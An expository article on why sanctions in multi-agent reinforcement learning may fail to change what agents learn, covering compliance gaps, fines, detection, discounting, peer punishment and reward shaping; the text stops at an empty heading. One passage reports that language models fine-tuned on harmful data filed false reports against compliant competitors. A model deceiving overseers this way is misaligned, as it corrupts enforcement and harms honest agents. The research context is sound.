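# Sanctions that fail to change what agents learn from in multi-agent reinforcement learning, and how to check for it

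## What a sanction has to change before agents can learn from it

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. At each time step, every agent receives an observation and chooses an action. Their combined actions change the environment, and each agent then receives a new observation and a single number, its reward. One run of this loop from start to finish is an episode. Training means playing many episodes and using the record to adjust each agent's policy, the rule it uses to pick actions. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) lists warehouse robots, self-driving cars and electronic markets as applications.

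Researchers also use these simulations to study cooperation. They choose a norm, such as leaving part of a resource alone, set a penalty for breaking it, and train agents to see whether they comply. This penalty is a sanction, whether the simulation's rules or other agents impose it. A sanction can be in the code and appear in the logs without agents learning anything from it. Agents learn from rewards, so a sanction that doesn't change their rewards has no effect on training.

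### Rewards, returns and updates

The standard formal model is the Markov game, or stochastic game. It consists of a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a function giving the probability of each next state, and a reward function for each agent. The reward function takes the current state, everyone's actions and the next state, and returns a number. (In most of the games below the agents see only part of the state.)

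This definition has no separate term for rules or punishments, so a sanction can enter it only by lowering the number that the reward function returns or by moving the game to a state in which the agent will earn less later. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) allows for both. In its "Markov game with sanctions", an action can punish another agent by making its future rewards less likely or later, without any immediate loss. Its definition of the game also marks certain events as sanctions, but the marking itself doesn't reduce the recipient's reward.

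Training tries to raise the return, which is the sum of an agent's rewards over the episode with later rewards counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much distant rewards matter. Chance affects every episode, so the target is the expected return, the average over many episodes. In this setting, "learned rewards" is a loose term for these returns, which agents receive and learn to expect, and not for a reward model, a separate network trained to score behaviour.

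Many algorithms also maintain a value estimate, V(s), which predicts the return from state s onward. The advantage is how much better an action did than that prediction. In the one-step form that Albrecht and colleagues give, it equals r + γV(s′) − V(s), where s′ is the next state. A policy-gradient algorithm then scales its update to the policy's parameters by the advantage, so the action becomes more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

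In a plain algorithm of this type, a fine affects the policy only through the advantage, so a negative reward does not by itself discourage an action. If the value estimate is −5, an episode that returns −2 has an advantage of +3, and the agent becomes more likely to repeat what it did.

### A field with a forbidden patch

In one example, four agents harvest a shared field. Each agent chooses once per episode whether to harvest where the rules allow or take from a forbidden patch, which yields 1 more in reward before any fine. The fine for taking from the patch is 3, and the environment detects each violation with probability 0.5. Because each agent makes only one choice per episode, its return is a single reward and discounting has no effect.

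The quantity that matters is the compliance gap, the agent's expected return from complying minus its expected return from violating, with the other agents' policies held fixed. Write h for the permitted harvest. Then:

- without the fine, the gap is h − (h + 1) = −1;
- with the fine, the gap is h − (h + 1 − 0.5 × 3) = +0.5.

The size of the permitted harvest cancels out of the gap. The gap includes only the violator's own return, so it also leaves out any harm the violation does to the other three agents. The fine changes the agent's best response, meaning the policy that earns it the most given what the others do, from violating to complying.

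Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that an agent learning on its own faces an ordinary single-agent decision problem only while the other agents' policies are fixed. They are not fixed in a training run where every agent is learning, so a compliance gap holds only for a particular set of the other agents' policies. In the simple field this makes no difference, because no agent's payoff depends on what the others choose. If the field could run out, or if the agents had to police each other, the gap could drift during training and change sign.

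The compliance gap directly affects learning. If an agent violates with probability p and its value estimate is accurate, the average advantage of violating is −(1 − p) times the gap, and the average advantage of complying is p times the gap. For an agent that violates half the time, the fine changes the average advantage of violating from +0.5 to −0.25, so the updates now push the agent towards compliance.

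Single episodes are much noisier than that. Under the same assumptions, an undetected violation has an advantage of +1.25 and a detected one has an advantage of −1.75. Half of all violations still push the agent towards violating again, so the sanction deters violations only on average.

### From the violation to the update

There are several steps between the written rule and that average, and the fine must carry through all of them. In the harvesting field, they happen in this order.

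1. An agent takes from the forbidden patch, and the code recognises the act as the one the rule forbids.
2. A random draw detects the violation half the time. In other simulations detection depends on another agent being close enough to punish and choosing to do it.
3. The environment subtracts 3 from a reward, which has to be the violator's. In PettingZoo, a software library of multi-agent environments, rewards sit in a dictionary with one entry per agent name, as PettingZoo's *Basic Usage* sets out. According to PettingZoo's *Parallel API*, each step of the environment returns these rewards separately from "infos", a place for extra information. A programmer can record a fine in the second and forget the first. Sample code in the textbook by Albrecht and colleagues discards the corresponding dictionary altogether, which does no harm as long as nothing in it was supposed to affect learning.
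4. The reward passes through any wrappers, pieces of code between environment and learner that alter observations, rewards or end-of-episode signals. Some reward changes at this stage are deliberate. *Sequential Social Dilemma Games*, a code repository kept by the GitHub user timf34, has an option for training on "inequity-averse" rewards, which include a deduction when an agent earns more or less than the others.
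5. The reward enters the training buffer, the stored observations, actions and rewards from which the learner computes its updates. It has to stand beside the action that earned it, or at least in the same agent's episode.
6. The algorithm adds up the stored rewards, with discounting, to get a return or an estimate of one.
7. It subtracts the value estimate to get the advantage.
8. It updates the policy.

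A penalty that appears only in a language model's prompt may change what the model does, but it does not change any return the model learns from unless someone trains the model on the resulting payoffs. The sanctions available to language-model players of a public goods game in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) are an example.

A sanction can fail along this path if it never arrives, reaches the wrong agent, is cancelled by something else, or is too small. If the fine of 3 is only written to the log file, the violator's gap stays at −1. If the code charges a neighbour instead, the violator's gap also stays at −1, and the neighbour loses 1.5 on average for each of the violator's violations. Splitting the fine equally among the four agents is a milder fault of the same kind. The log still shows a total of 3 for each detected violation, but the violator loses only 0.75 of it, so its gap is −0.625.

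Cancellation can be harder to see because each log entry looks right on its own. Suppose a later step adds the 3 back to the violator's reward before the episode ends. The log then contains a real fine, applied to the right agent at the right time, but the violator's undiscounted return is still h + 1. Faults in environment code can also last. *PettingZoo* (2020), which introduced the library of the same name, mentions bugs in two cases that "went unnoticed for a long time".

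A sanction can fail without any bug because the penalty is too small. If the fine is lowered to 1 and passes along the whole path intact, the violator's expected return falls by 0.5, and comparing returns with and without the fine will show the difference. But the compliance gap only moves from −1 to −0.5, so agents that maximise their return will go on violating. Showing that a sanction changes returns is therefore not enough. The compliance gap has to change sign, which in the field requires an expected fine larger than the gain of 1.

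### The commons and clean-up games

Experiments on sanctions usually use richer settings than a single choice. Two games on a small grid recur, and *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) describes both in versions that later work often follows. In both games, five agents move around, see a 15-by-15 window of the grid, and earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect.

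In Harvest, the commons game, apples grow back faster where other apples remain. At each step, an empty spot regrows an apple with probability 0.05 if three or more apples are nearby, 0.02 if two are, 0.005 if one is, and zero if none are. A patch that the agents pick clean therefore stays empty until the episode ends after 1,000 steps. Each agent gains by picking quickly, but the group does better if everyone holds back. The four-agent field is a simpler game of the same kind.

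In Cleanup, the public goods game, apples grow in an orchard only if somebody removes waste from a separate body of water. Each episode begins with too much waste for any apples to grow. An agent that is cleaning is not picking apples, and the others can eat the apples its work allows to grow. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) contrasts "symmetric restraint" in Harvest, where every agent faces the same temptation, with "asymmetric provision" in Cleanup, where the cleaners make the sacrifice and everybody benefits. Such dilemmas remain difficult even for much stronger agents. *OpenSocialJax* (2026), which includes a newer clean-up game, tested two dilemmas, and no current frontier model fully resolved either.

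The sanction in these games is usually a beam that one agent fires at another, but its effects vary widely. In Hughes and colleagues' version, a hit deducts 1 from the user's reward and 50 from the target's, and a miss deducts nothing. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) keeps those numbers. The version of Cleanup in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) has the same two deductions and also removes the target for 25 steps. In Vinitsky and colleagues' games, a first hit freezes the target for 25 steps and marks it. A second hit while the mark lasts removes the target for another 25 steps and deducts 10.

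*Gossip Agents* (2026) uses a version of Harvest in which the beam's only effect is to remove the target temporarily. The target loses whatever reward it would have earned in that time. An agent that was collecting an apple every ten steps would lose about 2.5 apples over 25 steps, and an agent in an exhausted field would lose nothing.

Agents also fire these beams for reasons unrelated to any norm. *Gossip Agents* summarises earlier work on Harvest in which agents learned to remove competitors, and the apples lasted because fewer agents were left to eat them, not because any had learned restraint. Vinitsky and colleagues also note that their agents hit each other to compete for food. When they gave agents a module for learning which behaviour the group punishes, returns rose in both games, but the number of hits in one game did not visibly change. They conclude that the improvement came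 from how agents used the beam. The number of punishments is therefore a poor guide to whether violating a norm increases an agent's return.

A better guide is the Schelling diagram, which Hughes and colleagues used to confirm that the two games are dilemmas. It plots what one agent earns by cooperating and by defecting against the number of others who cooperate. The vertical distance between the curves is in effect a compliance gap, with cooperation standing in for compliance. Both behaviours are impractical to write by hand in games this complex, so the researchers trained agents in altered environments. In Harvest they barred some agents from picking in sparse areas, and in Cleanup they took away some agents' ability to clean and gave the rest a small group reward. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) describes the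 Cleanup result, in which a free-rider alongside four cooperators earned more than a fifth cooperator would have, so the gap there is negative.

The same experiments show that making a sanction available guarantees little. Every agent had the fining beam, and each hit took 50 from the target's reward, so fining slightly more than one in fifty violations would have outweighed a gain of one apple. Ordinary learners still failed to reach good outcomes for the group in either game. The beam only works if an agent fires it, and firing takes 1 from that agent's reward and brings no direct reward in return.

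Hughes and colleagues then changed the agents' rewards so that an agent lost reward when it fell behind the others. In Harvest, one such agent among the five was enough to make the apples last, because it fined the over-harvesters, although the group lost much of its income to fines. In Cleanup, the same change did not help. The researchers argue that this is because punishing a free-rider does not directly make cleaning more attractive. An agent can stop doing what it was fined for without starting to clean.

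## Choosing the size, timing and target of a penalty

The problem with fines in Cleanup lies in the sanction's design, so checking that the code applies the fine would not reveal it. The designer of a sanction has to decide what triggers it, who detects the violation, who pays, how much, when, and where the money goes. A bad choice on any of these can leave agents better off breaking the rule.

### Trigger, detection and payer

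The trigger should be something that learners can tell apart from permitted behaviour. In *NormGym* (2026), where agents have to work out an unstated norm, the environment deducts 20 for each violation and pays 10 for each advance towards the goal. The tests used two agents trained with deep Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action. Without penalties, they finished the task in 100% and 98.3% of episodes on familiar layouts. With penalties, they finished in only 10.7% and 16.0%. Episodes in which they both finished and kept to the norm rose only from 6.7% to 8.0% and from 8.7% to 12.7%. The penalties were large enough to put the agents off the task, but the agents still didn't learn to comply reliably. (The comparison also removed a penalty of 5 for collisions, so the norm fine may not account for the whole drop.)

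The environment is the simplest detector because it has the full state and every action. Sun, Chang and colleagues (2019) consider a setting with no central authority in *A Regulation Enforcement Solution for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their detector classifies an agent as compliant or not from its past actions or rewards, and the compliant agents then boycott the violators. They note that one simple rule is enough to detect a violation when a shared resource has a quota. Their stated goal is for every agent's return from complying to be at least as high as from violating, which is a compliance gap of zero or more.

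Agents can also report each other, but they may lie. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested a rule that removed any reported agent and set its later rewards to zero. Language models fine-tuned on unrelated harmful data filed false reports against competitors, and in two of three environments the rule removed compliant agents nearly as fast as violators.

False alarms weaken a sanction because they penalize compliance too. If a violator is fined F with probability p and a complier is fined F with probability q, the sanction deters violation only by the difference in expected fines, (p − q)F. In the harvesting field, with F = 3, p = 0.5 and q = 0.2, this difference is 0.9, less than the gain of 1 from violating. Violating therefore yields more reward than complying, even though the logs would contain more fines than they would without false alarms.

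The payer, as the field showed, has to be the agent that chose the violation.

### How much, and how soon

Suppose that a violation brings a gain g now and that, with probability p, a fine F follows k steps later. Discounting multiplies the fine by γᵏ, so violating changes the agent's expected return by g − pFγᵏ. If there are no false alarms, the sanction deters when

pFγᵏ > g.

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), an economic model of crime first published in 1968, gives this condition for an immediate fine. Becker writes the expected utility of an offence as pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y), where p is the probability of punishment, Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment in money terms and U converts money into utility. If utility is proportional to money, this reduces to Y − pf. The offence is then worthwhile only if its income exceeds that of the legal alternative by more than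 pf.

For a gain of 1 and a fine of 3, the harvesting field gives these values:

| Detection probability | Delay | Discounted expected fine | Compliance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | none | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | none | 1.50 | +0.50 |
| 0.5 | 50 steps, γ = 0.99 | 0.91 | −0.09 |

The delayed case assumes that the episode runs for at least 50 steps after the harvest, because otherwise the fine never arrives. At this discount factor, the fine deters only if it arrives within 40 steps. At a discount factor of 0.9, it has to arrive within three. The discount factor is usually a setting of the learner, not of the environment, so the same environment can deter one learner but not another. Undiscounted totals hide the problem because they would show a gap of +0.5 even with the 50-step delay. The designer can shorten the delay or, if it stays at 50 steps, raise the fine to at least 3.31.

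Raising the fine can also make up for poor detection, up to a point. Becker shows that if offenders are indifferent to risk, only the probability of detection multiplied by the fine matters, so a government could save money by catching fewer people and punishing them harder. Agents trained to maximize expected return are also indifferent to risk, but they learn from samples. A fine of 150 with a detection probability of 0.01 has the same expected value, 1.5, as the fine of 3 with a probability of 0.5. But more than a third of batches containing 100 violations would contain no fine at all, and in those batches every violation appears to gain the agent 1. Becker reports that judges commonly believe the chance of conviction deters more than the severity of the sentence, which in his model implies that offenders like risk. Learning agents could show the same pattern because of sampling alone,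 even if they are indifferent to risk.

Some designs spread the penalty over time. In *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025), a supervisor responds to an alarm by deducting a penalty λ at each of H consecutive steps, and the stated condition is that λH must exceed the largest gain. That is enough for a single violation, but if the agent can collect the gain again at every step of the window, λ alone must exceed it. With the 25-step window that the paper recommends for its traffic-control experiment, the required λ is then 25 times as large. Discounting also matters a little, since 25 deductions of λ are worth about 22λ at a discount factor of 0.99.

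### Where the money goes

When the environment deducts a fine, the deducted reward usually goes to no agent. If the environment redistributes it instead, some may return to the violator. Suppose the environment split the fines in the field equally among all four agents. The violator would get back a quarter of its own fine, so its expected net fine would fall from 1.5 to 1.125 and the compliance gap would shrink to +0.125. What the other three receive doesn't change their gaps, because they get it whether or not they comply.

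In peer punishment, one agent usually gives up some of its own payoff to reduce another's. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) points out that this destroys value twice, since both agents lose and nobody receives what they lost. The group is better off only if the resulting rise in cooperation is worth more than both losses combined.

### Removal as a penalty

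Some beams only remove their target and deduct nothing. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) gave agents in a commons game a "time-out beam" that removes its target for 25 steps. They argue that removal is more realistic than a fine because it affects play within the game and not just the scores.

An agent that would have collected h apples per step loses h(1 + γ + … + γ²⁴) when it is removed for 25 steps, or about 22h at the study's discount factor of 0.99. If half of all violations lead to a hit and each violation gains one apple, removal deters only agents that would otherwise collect more than about 0.09 apples per step, or one every 11 steps.

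In the experiment, this loss could fall to zero. After about 900 episodes of training, the agents harvested so well that they began to exhaust the apples. At worst, none were left by about step 500 of a roughly 1,000-step episode, so an agent removed after that point lost nothing. This kind of penalty is therefore weakest after over-harvesting has used up the apples.

Becker measures the cost of prison to the prisoner as the discounted sum of forgone earnings plus the value the prisoner places on lost freedom and consumption. This cost is generally higher for people who could earn more outside. A simulated agent removed from the game bears only the lost earnings, unless the designer adds a penalty for removal to its reward function.

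The agents also used the beam mainly against competitors. They stopped firing it early in training, when it brought no benefit, but resumed when apples became scarce and later used it even when apples were plentiful. After 3,000 episodes, agents that used the beam earned more than agents that did not, regardless of how many others used it. A beam used this way may hit restrained harvesters as well as greedy ones. It deters over-harvesting only to the extent that it hits greedy harvesters more often than restrained ones, as with a detector that raises false alarms.

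### Why agents may never punish

When an agent gives up reward to punish another, it loses that reward immediately. It benefits only if the target changes its behaviour, which for most learners happens through updates after that episode, and every other agent shares the benefit. The punisher's return for the episode therefore includes the whole loss and little of the gain, so punishing tends to have a negative advantage and becomes rarer. Each agent gets more reward by leaving punishment to others, which is the second-order free-rider problem. Once every agent has stopped punishing, the detection probability is effectively zero, and a correctly coded penalty has no effect on anyone's reward, however large it is.

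Dasgupta and Musolesi (2025), in *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation*, tested how much the punisher's own payoff matters. Five agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs, where each player earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Punishing reduced the punisher's payoff by 10 and the target's by 3. If the target had defected, the environment then gave the punisher a bounty of 7 in one version, for a net loss of 3, and 12 in the other, for a net gain of 2.

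When punishing left the punisher with a net loss, no population learned to punish and all of them ended up defecting. This happened even when agents could see each other's reputations and choose partners accordingly, which might have repaid punishers indirectly. When punishing brought a net gain, cooperation became the norm in every population. The fine on the target was 3 in both versions.

Agents in the failed runs must still have punished sometimes, because at least a fifth of the time they chose at random whether to punish. But random punishment falls on cooperators and defectors at the same rate, so it leaves the compliance gap unchanged.

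I think the successful version is weaker evidence for enforcement without an authority than it looks.

 The environment has to know who defected in order to pay the bounty, and an environment that knows this could fine the defectors itself.

The same experiments compared direct punishment, in which the two players judge each other after each round, with third-party punishment, in which a randomly chosen outsider judges each player. Agents using direct punishment at first punished cooperators widely, and cooperation began to rise sharply only around episode 350, after they had learned to target defectors. Third-party punishment led to more cooperation than direct punishment, and combining the two led to the most. Direct punishment still produced the highest total reward, because by the end agents rarely gave up reward to punish.

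Rare punishment can therefore mean that the sanction works or that no agent uses it. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026), a study of learning agents that sell assets in a shared market, tests for this by forcing one agent to deviate from the learned pattern. It then compares the deviator's costs with and without the other agent's learned response. Deviations had become less frequent after about episode 18,000 of training. In the forced test, the response cost the deviator enough to offset its gain, which supports deterrence as the reason for the decline.

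Language models also seem to avoid costly punishment, at least when they write the rules. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), groups of models deliberated over rules for three environments, including a public goods game in which an agent could pay 1 token to take 3 from another. None of the 30 runs produced a rule telling agents to punish at their own expense. Every penalty the models proposed would be administered by the simulation or an overseer.

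### Paying the fine to the punisher

Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien (2021), in *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents*, get around the free-rider problem by giving the fine to the punisher. At each step, their mechanism pairs agents at random. Each agent chooses a move and names a move to penalise. If its partner made that move, the fine passes from the partner to the agent. An agent loses nothing for a wrong guess, and the transfers don't change the group's total reward.

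The experiments used a public goods game with 32, 64 and 128 agents. Each contributor puts in 1, and the game doubles the total and divides it equally among all agents. In a group of 64, an agent therefore gains about 0.97 by not contributing. The fines ranged from 20 to 300. Cooperation exceeded 90% at all three group sizes and increased with larger fines.

Fines that large can be necessary, even though the gain from defecting is only 0.97, because agents could penalise cooperation as easily as defection. Early in training, when choices are close to random, the two kinds of penalty nearly cancel. If defectors are one percentage point more likely than cooperators to be fined, a fine of 160 produces a deterrent of 1.6, while a fine of 20 produces only 0.2.

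With 64 agents and a fine of 160, about 50 agents ended up penalising defection and about 14 penalising cooperation. A defector would then lose about 125 per step on average and a cooperator about 35, so the compliance gap is close to +89. But with about 60 agents cooperating, an agent would earn roughly 150 per step by penalising cooperation and only about 10 by penalising defection. Those penalising defection could gain by switching, so the cooperation may last only because agents have largely stopped exploring. Schmid and colleagues found no stable equilibrium in their two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, and they similarly suggest that falling exploration may explain why learning settled on cooperation anyway.

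### Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation

*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, APC, in which the policy chooses only moves in the game and a formula determines whether the agent punishes and how hard. Punishing still reduces the agent's own reward, but the agent can't learn to stop punishing.

Each agent first trains a network to predict which moves by another agent would hurt its own reward most. The network assigns each possible move a probability, and a move counts as defection if its probability is higher than if all moves were equally likely. The severity is that probability divided by the highest one the network assigns to any move, so the worst move gets the full fine. In a public goods game with partial contributions, giving nothing had a severity of 1, the two partial contributions had severities of 0.79 and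 0.70, and a full contribution had a severity of 0.

APC starts with a punishment probability of 1, then sets it to 1 minus the share of past time windows in which punishment was ineffective. It counts punishment as ineffective in a window if the other agent's defection rate is not near zero and either has not fallen since the previous window or is close to its past average.

In the basic public goods game, five agents each hold 1 unit, and the game triples contributions before dividing them. A contributor gets back 0.6 of its own unit, so withholding it gains 0.4. If all four other agents punish, each fine has to exceed 0.1 to deter withholding. In the experiments, a fine of 0.2 produced full cooperation only when punishing cost 0.4 or less, while a fine of 0.3 was enough at every cost tested, up to 1.4. The fine needed in practice was therefore two to three times the theoretical minimum.

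Tang and colleagues also ran APC in four richer games:

- In the Coin Game, taking a coin of the partner's colour earns 1 and costs the partner 2.
- In a snowdrift game, clearing snow gives everyone 6 and costs the clearer 4.
- In a stag hunt, agents can hunt a hare alone for 1 or a stag together for a shared 10.
- In Foraging, some agents can take forbidden berries worth 4 instead of ordinary ones worth 3, which permanently lowers the value of the ordinary berries to 1.

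The fines were 1.1, 2.1, 0.4 and 0.7 respectively, and the punishing agent lost the same amount as the fine. Foraging is the most similar to the field with the forbidden patch. Its fine is smaller than the extra reward of 1 from a forbidden berry, so at least two agents have to punish to deter an agent from taking one.

The baselines included independent learners with an added punishment action, three methods that influence other learners or mix rewards between them, and three methods built around punishment. APC learned fastest in the Coin Game and the snowdrift game and did best in Foraging, where none of the baselines stopped agents from taking the forbidden berries. D3C, which mixes the agents' rewards, did well in the Coin Game and the snowdrift game but did worse than the independent learners in Foraging. A baseline based on Schmid and colleagues' mechanism did worse than the independent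 learners in Foraging, the snowdrift game and the stag hunt. Tang and colleagues attribute this to agents pursuing the rewards for punishing and neglecting the game itself.

They then removed parts of APC and measured the group's total reward from the game, averaged over five runs:

| Version | Coin Game | Snowdrift | Stag hunt | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full APC | 24.63 | 119.62 | 18.96 | 439.28 |
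| Untrained detector | 0.01 | 31.80 | 0.01 | 60.65 |
| Punishment probability fixed at 1 | 24.62 | 119.46 | 18.96 | 438.76 |

Detecting harmful moves mattered far more than adapting the probability of punishment. An untrained network punishes moves regardless of the harm they do, so its fines give agents little reason to prefer one move over another. Fixing the probability at 1 made almost no difference when all the agents used APC, because they soon stopped defecting, which left little to punish.

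The adaptive probability reduces the punisher's loss of payoff against an opponent that never changes, because APC gradually stops punishing it. But APC could stop punishing a slow learner too soon. In the basic public goods game, with the fine of 0.7 that Tang and colleagues use, four punishers deter a defector only while each punishes with a probability above about one in seven. If the opponent takes too many windows to respond, the probability could fall below that level, and defection would again bring a higher payoff than cooperation.

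## Recognising reward changes that leave behaviour unchanged

Some additions to the reward can't change an agent's best policy, even if they are large and the code applies them correctly. The choice between two policies, π and π′, depends on the difference between their expected returns. If an added reward contributes the same total B to both, B cancels: (U(π) + B) − (U(π′) + B) = U(π) − U(π′). It cancels in the compliance gap in the same way. The designer of a sanction therefore has to work out whether the total it adds to an agent's return depends on that agent's own policy.

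### Constant charges

Suppose the environment deducts c from every agent at every step, as a standing penalty on a group that has misbehaved. Over an episode of T steps, each agent loses

c(1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹) = c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

whatever it does. With c = 0.1, T = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, this comes to almost exactly 10. The training curves would fall sharply when the charge started, but no compliance gap would move.

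The proof holds only if T is the same for every policy. Suppose instead that the episode ends when the apples run out, after 60 steps if an agent over-harvests and after 100 if it doesn't. Ignoring discounting, the charge totals 6 for the over-harvester and 10 for the restrained agent, so it shifts the gap between their returns by 4 in favour of over-harvesting.

A charge can also stop removal from working as a penalty. If the charge applies only to agents in play, an agent on a 25-step time-out avoids it. An agent that collects an apple every 20 steps earns 0.05 per step on average, so with a charge of 0.05 per step, it would lose no reward on average by being removed.

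### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a much wider class of harmless additions. The designer chooses a potential Φ, which assigns a number to each state, and adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over an episode of n steps, the discounted additions are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + γⁿ⁻¹(γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)) = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

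The sum telescopes because every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The agent cannot influence the starting state, so Φ(s₀) is the same for all its policies. If the episode never ends, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero, provided γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded.

If the episode does end, that term remains, and the agent may be able to influence it. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which an agent can finish in a state with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, or in one with no reward and a potential of 1,000. Shaping changes these final rewards to 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the unrewarded state whenever γ exceeds about 0.1. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops fixes this, and it must be done even when the training code cuts the episode off after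 a fixed number of steps.

The same condition explains why a constant charge is harmless only in some episodes. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that adding a constant c to every reward is the same as shaping with the constant potential c/(γ − 1). For a charge of 0.1 (c = −0.1) at γ = 0.99, that potential is +10. An episode that ends after n steps leaves the agent with γⁿ × 10, which is larger the sooner the episode ends.

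Ng and colleagues' result also has a converse: any added reward that is not potential-based will change the optimal policy in some environment. That environment may not be the one the sanction was designed for. For example, a fine of 1 for taking from the forbidden patch is not potential-based, yet violating remains the best policy in the field.

### Shaping with several agents

*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extended the result to games. If the other agents' policies stay fixed, the telescoping sum shows that shaping lowers an agent's return by Φ(s₀) whichever policy it follows, so its best responses stay the same. The game's Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own, therefore stay the same too. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum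 Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) proved this and its converse for a separate potential for each agent, with zero potential at terminal states. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko) later extended the guarantee to potentials that change during training.

A reward change can leave the set of equilibria unchanged and still affect which one agents learn. In Devlin and Kudenko's 2011 experiment, the first agent chose between a safe branch worth 9 and a risky branch where the two agents earned 10 if they picked the same action and lost 10 if they didn't. Without shaping, the agents learned to coordinate on the 10 in 72% of runs. With a potential that favoured coordination, they did so in every run. With one that favoured miscoordination, they never did, and settled on the safe branch instead. They learned to miscoordinate only when Devlin and Kudenko replaced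 the potential with plain bonuses of 5, 10 and 30 for entering certain states.

A sanction that amounts to shaping could seem to work in an experiment because it has steered the agents towards an equilibrium that the game already had. It can do this because shaping has the same effect on these learners as changing their initial value estimates, which influence what they try early on. Even a single agent's learning can be sensitive to those estimates. In a 25-by-25 grid, Müller and Kudenko used the true optimal values as the potential, which should be the best possible guide, but learners whose estimates started at −1 or 1 still hadn't converged after 100,000 training steps.

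Shaping can even create an equilibrium if it violates the condition on final states. Grześ takes the same coordination game, ends it after two steps and puts a large potential on the miscoordination state. Without discounting, any potential above 20 makes miscoordination an equilibrium, because neither agent can do better by switching.

### A mark that costs 3 and pays 3 back

Suppose the environment deducts 3 from an agent's reward when it marks the agent as an offender and adds 3 back when the mark lifts. This rule is potential-based shaping without discounting, where the potential Φ is −3 while the agent carries the mark and 0 otherwise. The shaping reward is −3 on marking, 0 while the mark lasts and +3 when it lifts. As long as the mark lifts before the episode ends, the addition cancels the deduction, whatever its size.

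With discounting, the rule is no longer potential-based, because a refund k steps later is worth only 3γᵏ. The fine then works like an interest-free loan to the environment, and the violator loses only the interest, 3(1 − γᵏ). For the gain of 1 and detection probability of 0.5 used in the harvesting field, but with longer episodes, the results are:

| Learner's discount factor | Refund arrives after | Net loss per detected violation | Compliance gap |
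|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any delay | 0 | −1 |
| 0.99 | 25 steps | 0.67 | −0.67 |
| 0.99 | 110 steps | 2.01 | just above 0 |
| 0.95 | 25 steps | 2.17 | +0.08 |
| 0.99 | never (episode ends first) | 3 | +0.50 |

To cancel the fine exactly at a discount factor of 0.99, a refund after 25 steps would have to be 3.86.

The last row restates the condition on final states. An agent that still carries the mark when the episode ends has a final potential of −3, not zero, and never recovers the fine. With 25-step marks and 1,000-step episodes, only violations near the end carry the full fine. A learner that can tell how much time is left might learn to comply only then.

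Mismatched discount factors do occur in practice. *SAT-MARL* (2020) computes its shaping rewards with a discount factor of 1, while its learners use 0.95 in most experiments. The paper acknowledges that the formal guarantee requires the two to match, and reports that the practical effect was negligible in its case. For the mark, the learner's discount factor decides whether the sanction deters at all. (The refund also cancels only the payment. If other agents treat a marked agent worse, the mark can still lower its return.)

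### Fines for what other agents do

In a one-shot game, each agent acts once and nobody can react. Suppose that agent i's payoff changes from uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) to

uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) + hᵢ(a₋ᵢ),

where a₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' actions. For any given a₋ᵢ, the extra term is the same whichever action agent i picks, so it can't change which action is best. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) uses the term "strategically equivalent" for games that differ only in this way, and they have the same best responses and Nash equilibria.

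A misdirected fine can have this form. Suppose the code in the harvesting field fines the three other agents 1 each for every violation it detects. If all four agents violate, each expects to lose 3 × 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, the same as if the code were correct. But an agent's own violation doesn't increase its own fines, so its compliance gap is still −1.

This fine does change how well the group can do. Without it, if all four agents violate, each gets h + 1, ignoring any harm the violations cause. With it, each gets h − 0.5, less than the h they would all get by complying. Each agent still gains 1 by violating, so the bug has created a social dilemma. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) shows more generally that such payments leave equilibria in place but can determine whether an equilibrium is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other outcome would help one player without hurting another.

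The result doesn't carry over to Markov games, because an agent's actions can influence what others do later, even if the others' policies are fixed, since those policies still respond to the state. Suppose the field runs for two rounds and the agents can see what happened in the first. If one agent's first-round violation raises each of the three others' probability of violating in the second round by q, it adds 1.5γq to the first agent's expected fines. At γ = 0.99, this exceeds the gain of 1 if q is above about 0.67, so the misdirected fine would deter violations in the first round, though not in the second.

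In a game like Harvest, an agent that strips a patch bare leaves its neighbours nothing to over-harvest there. If the environment fines that agent for its neighbours' violations, stripping the patch reduces its fines.

### Sharing the fine among the group

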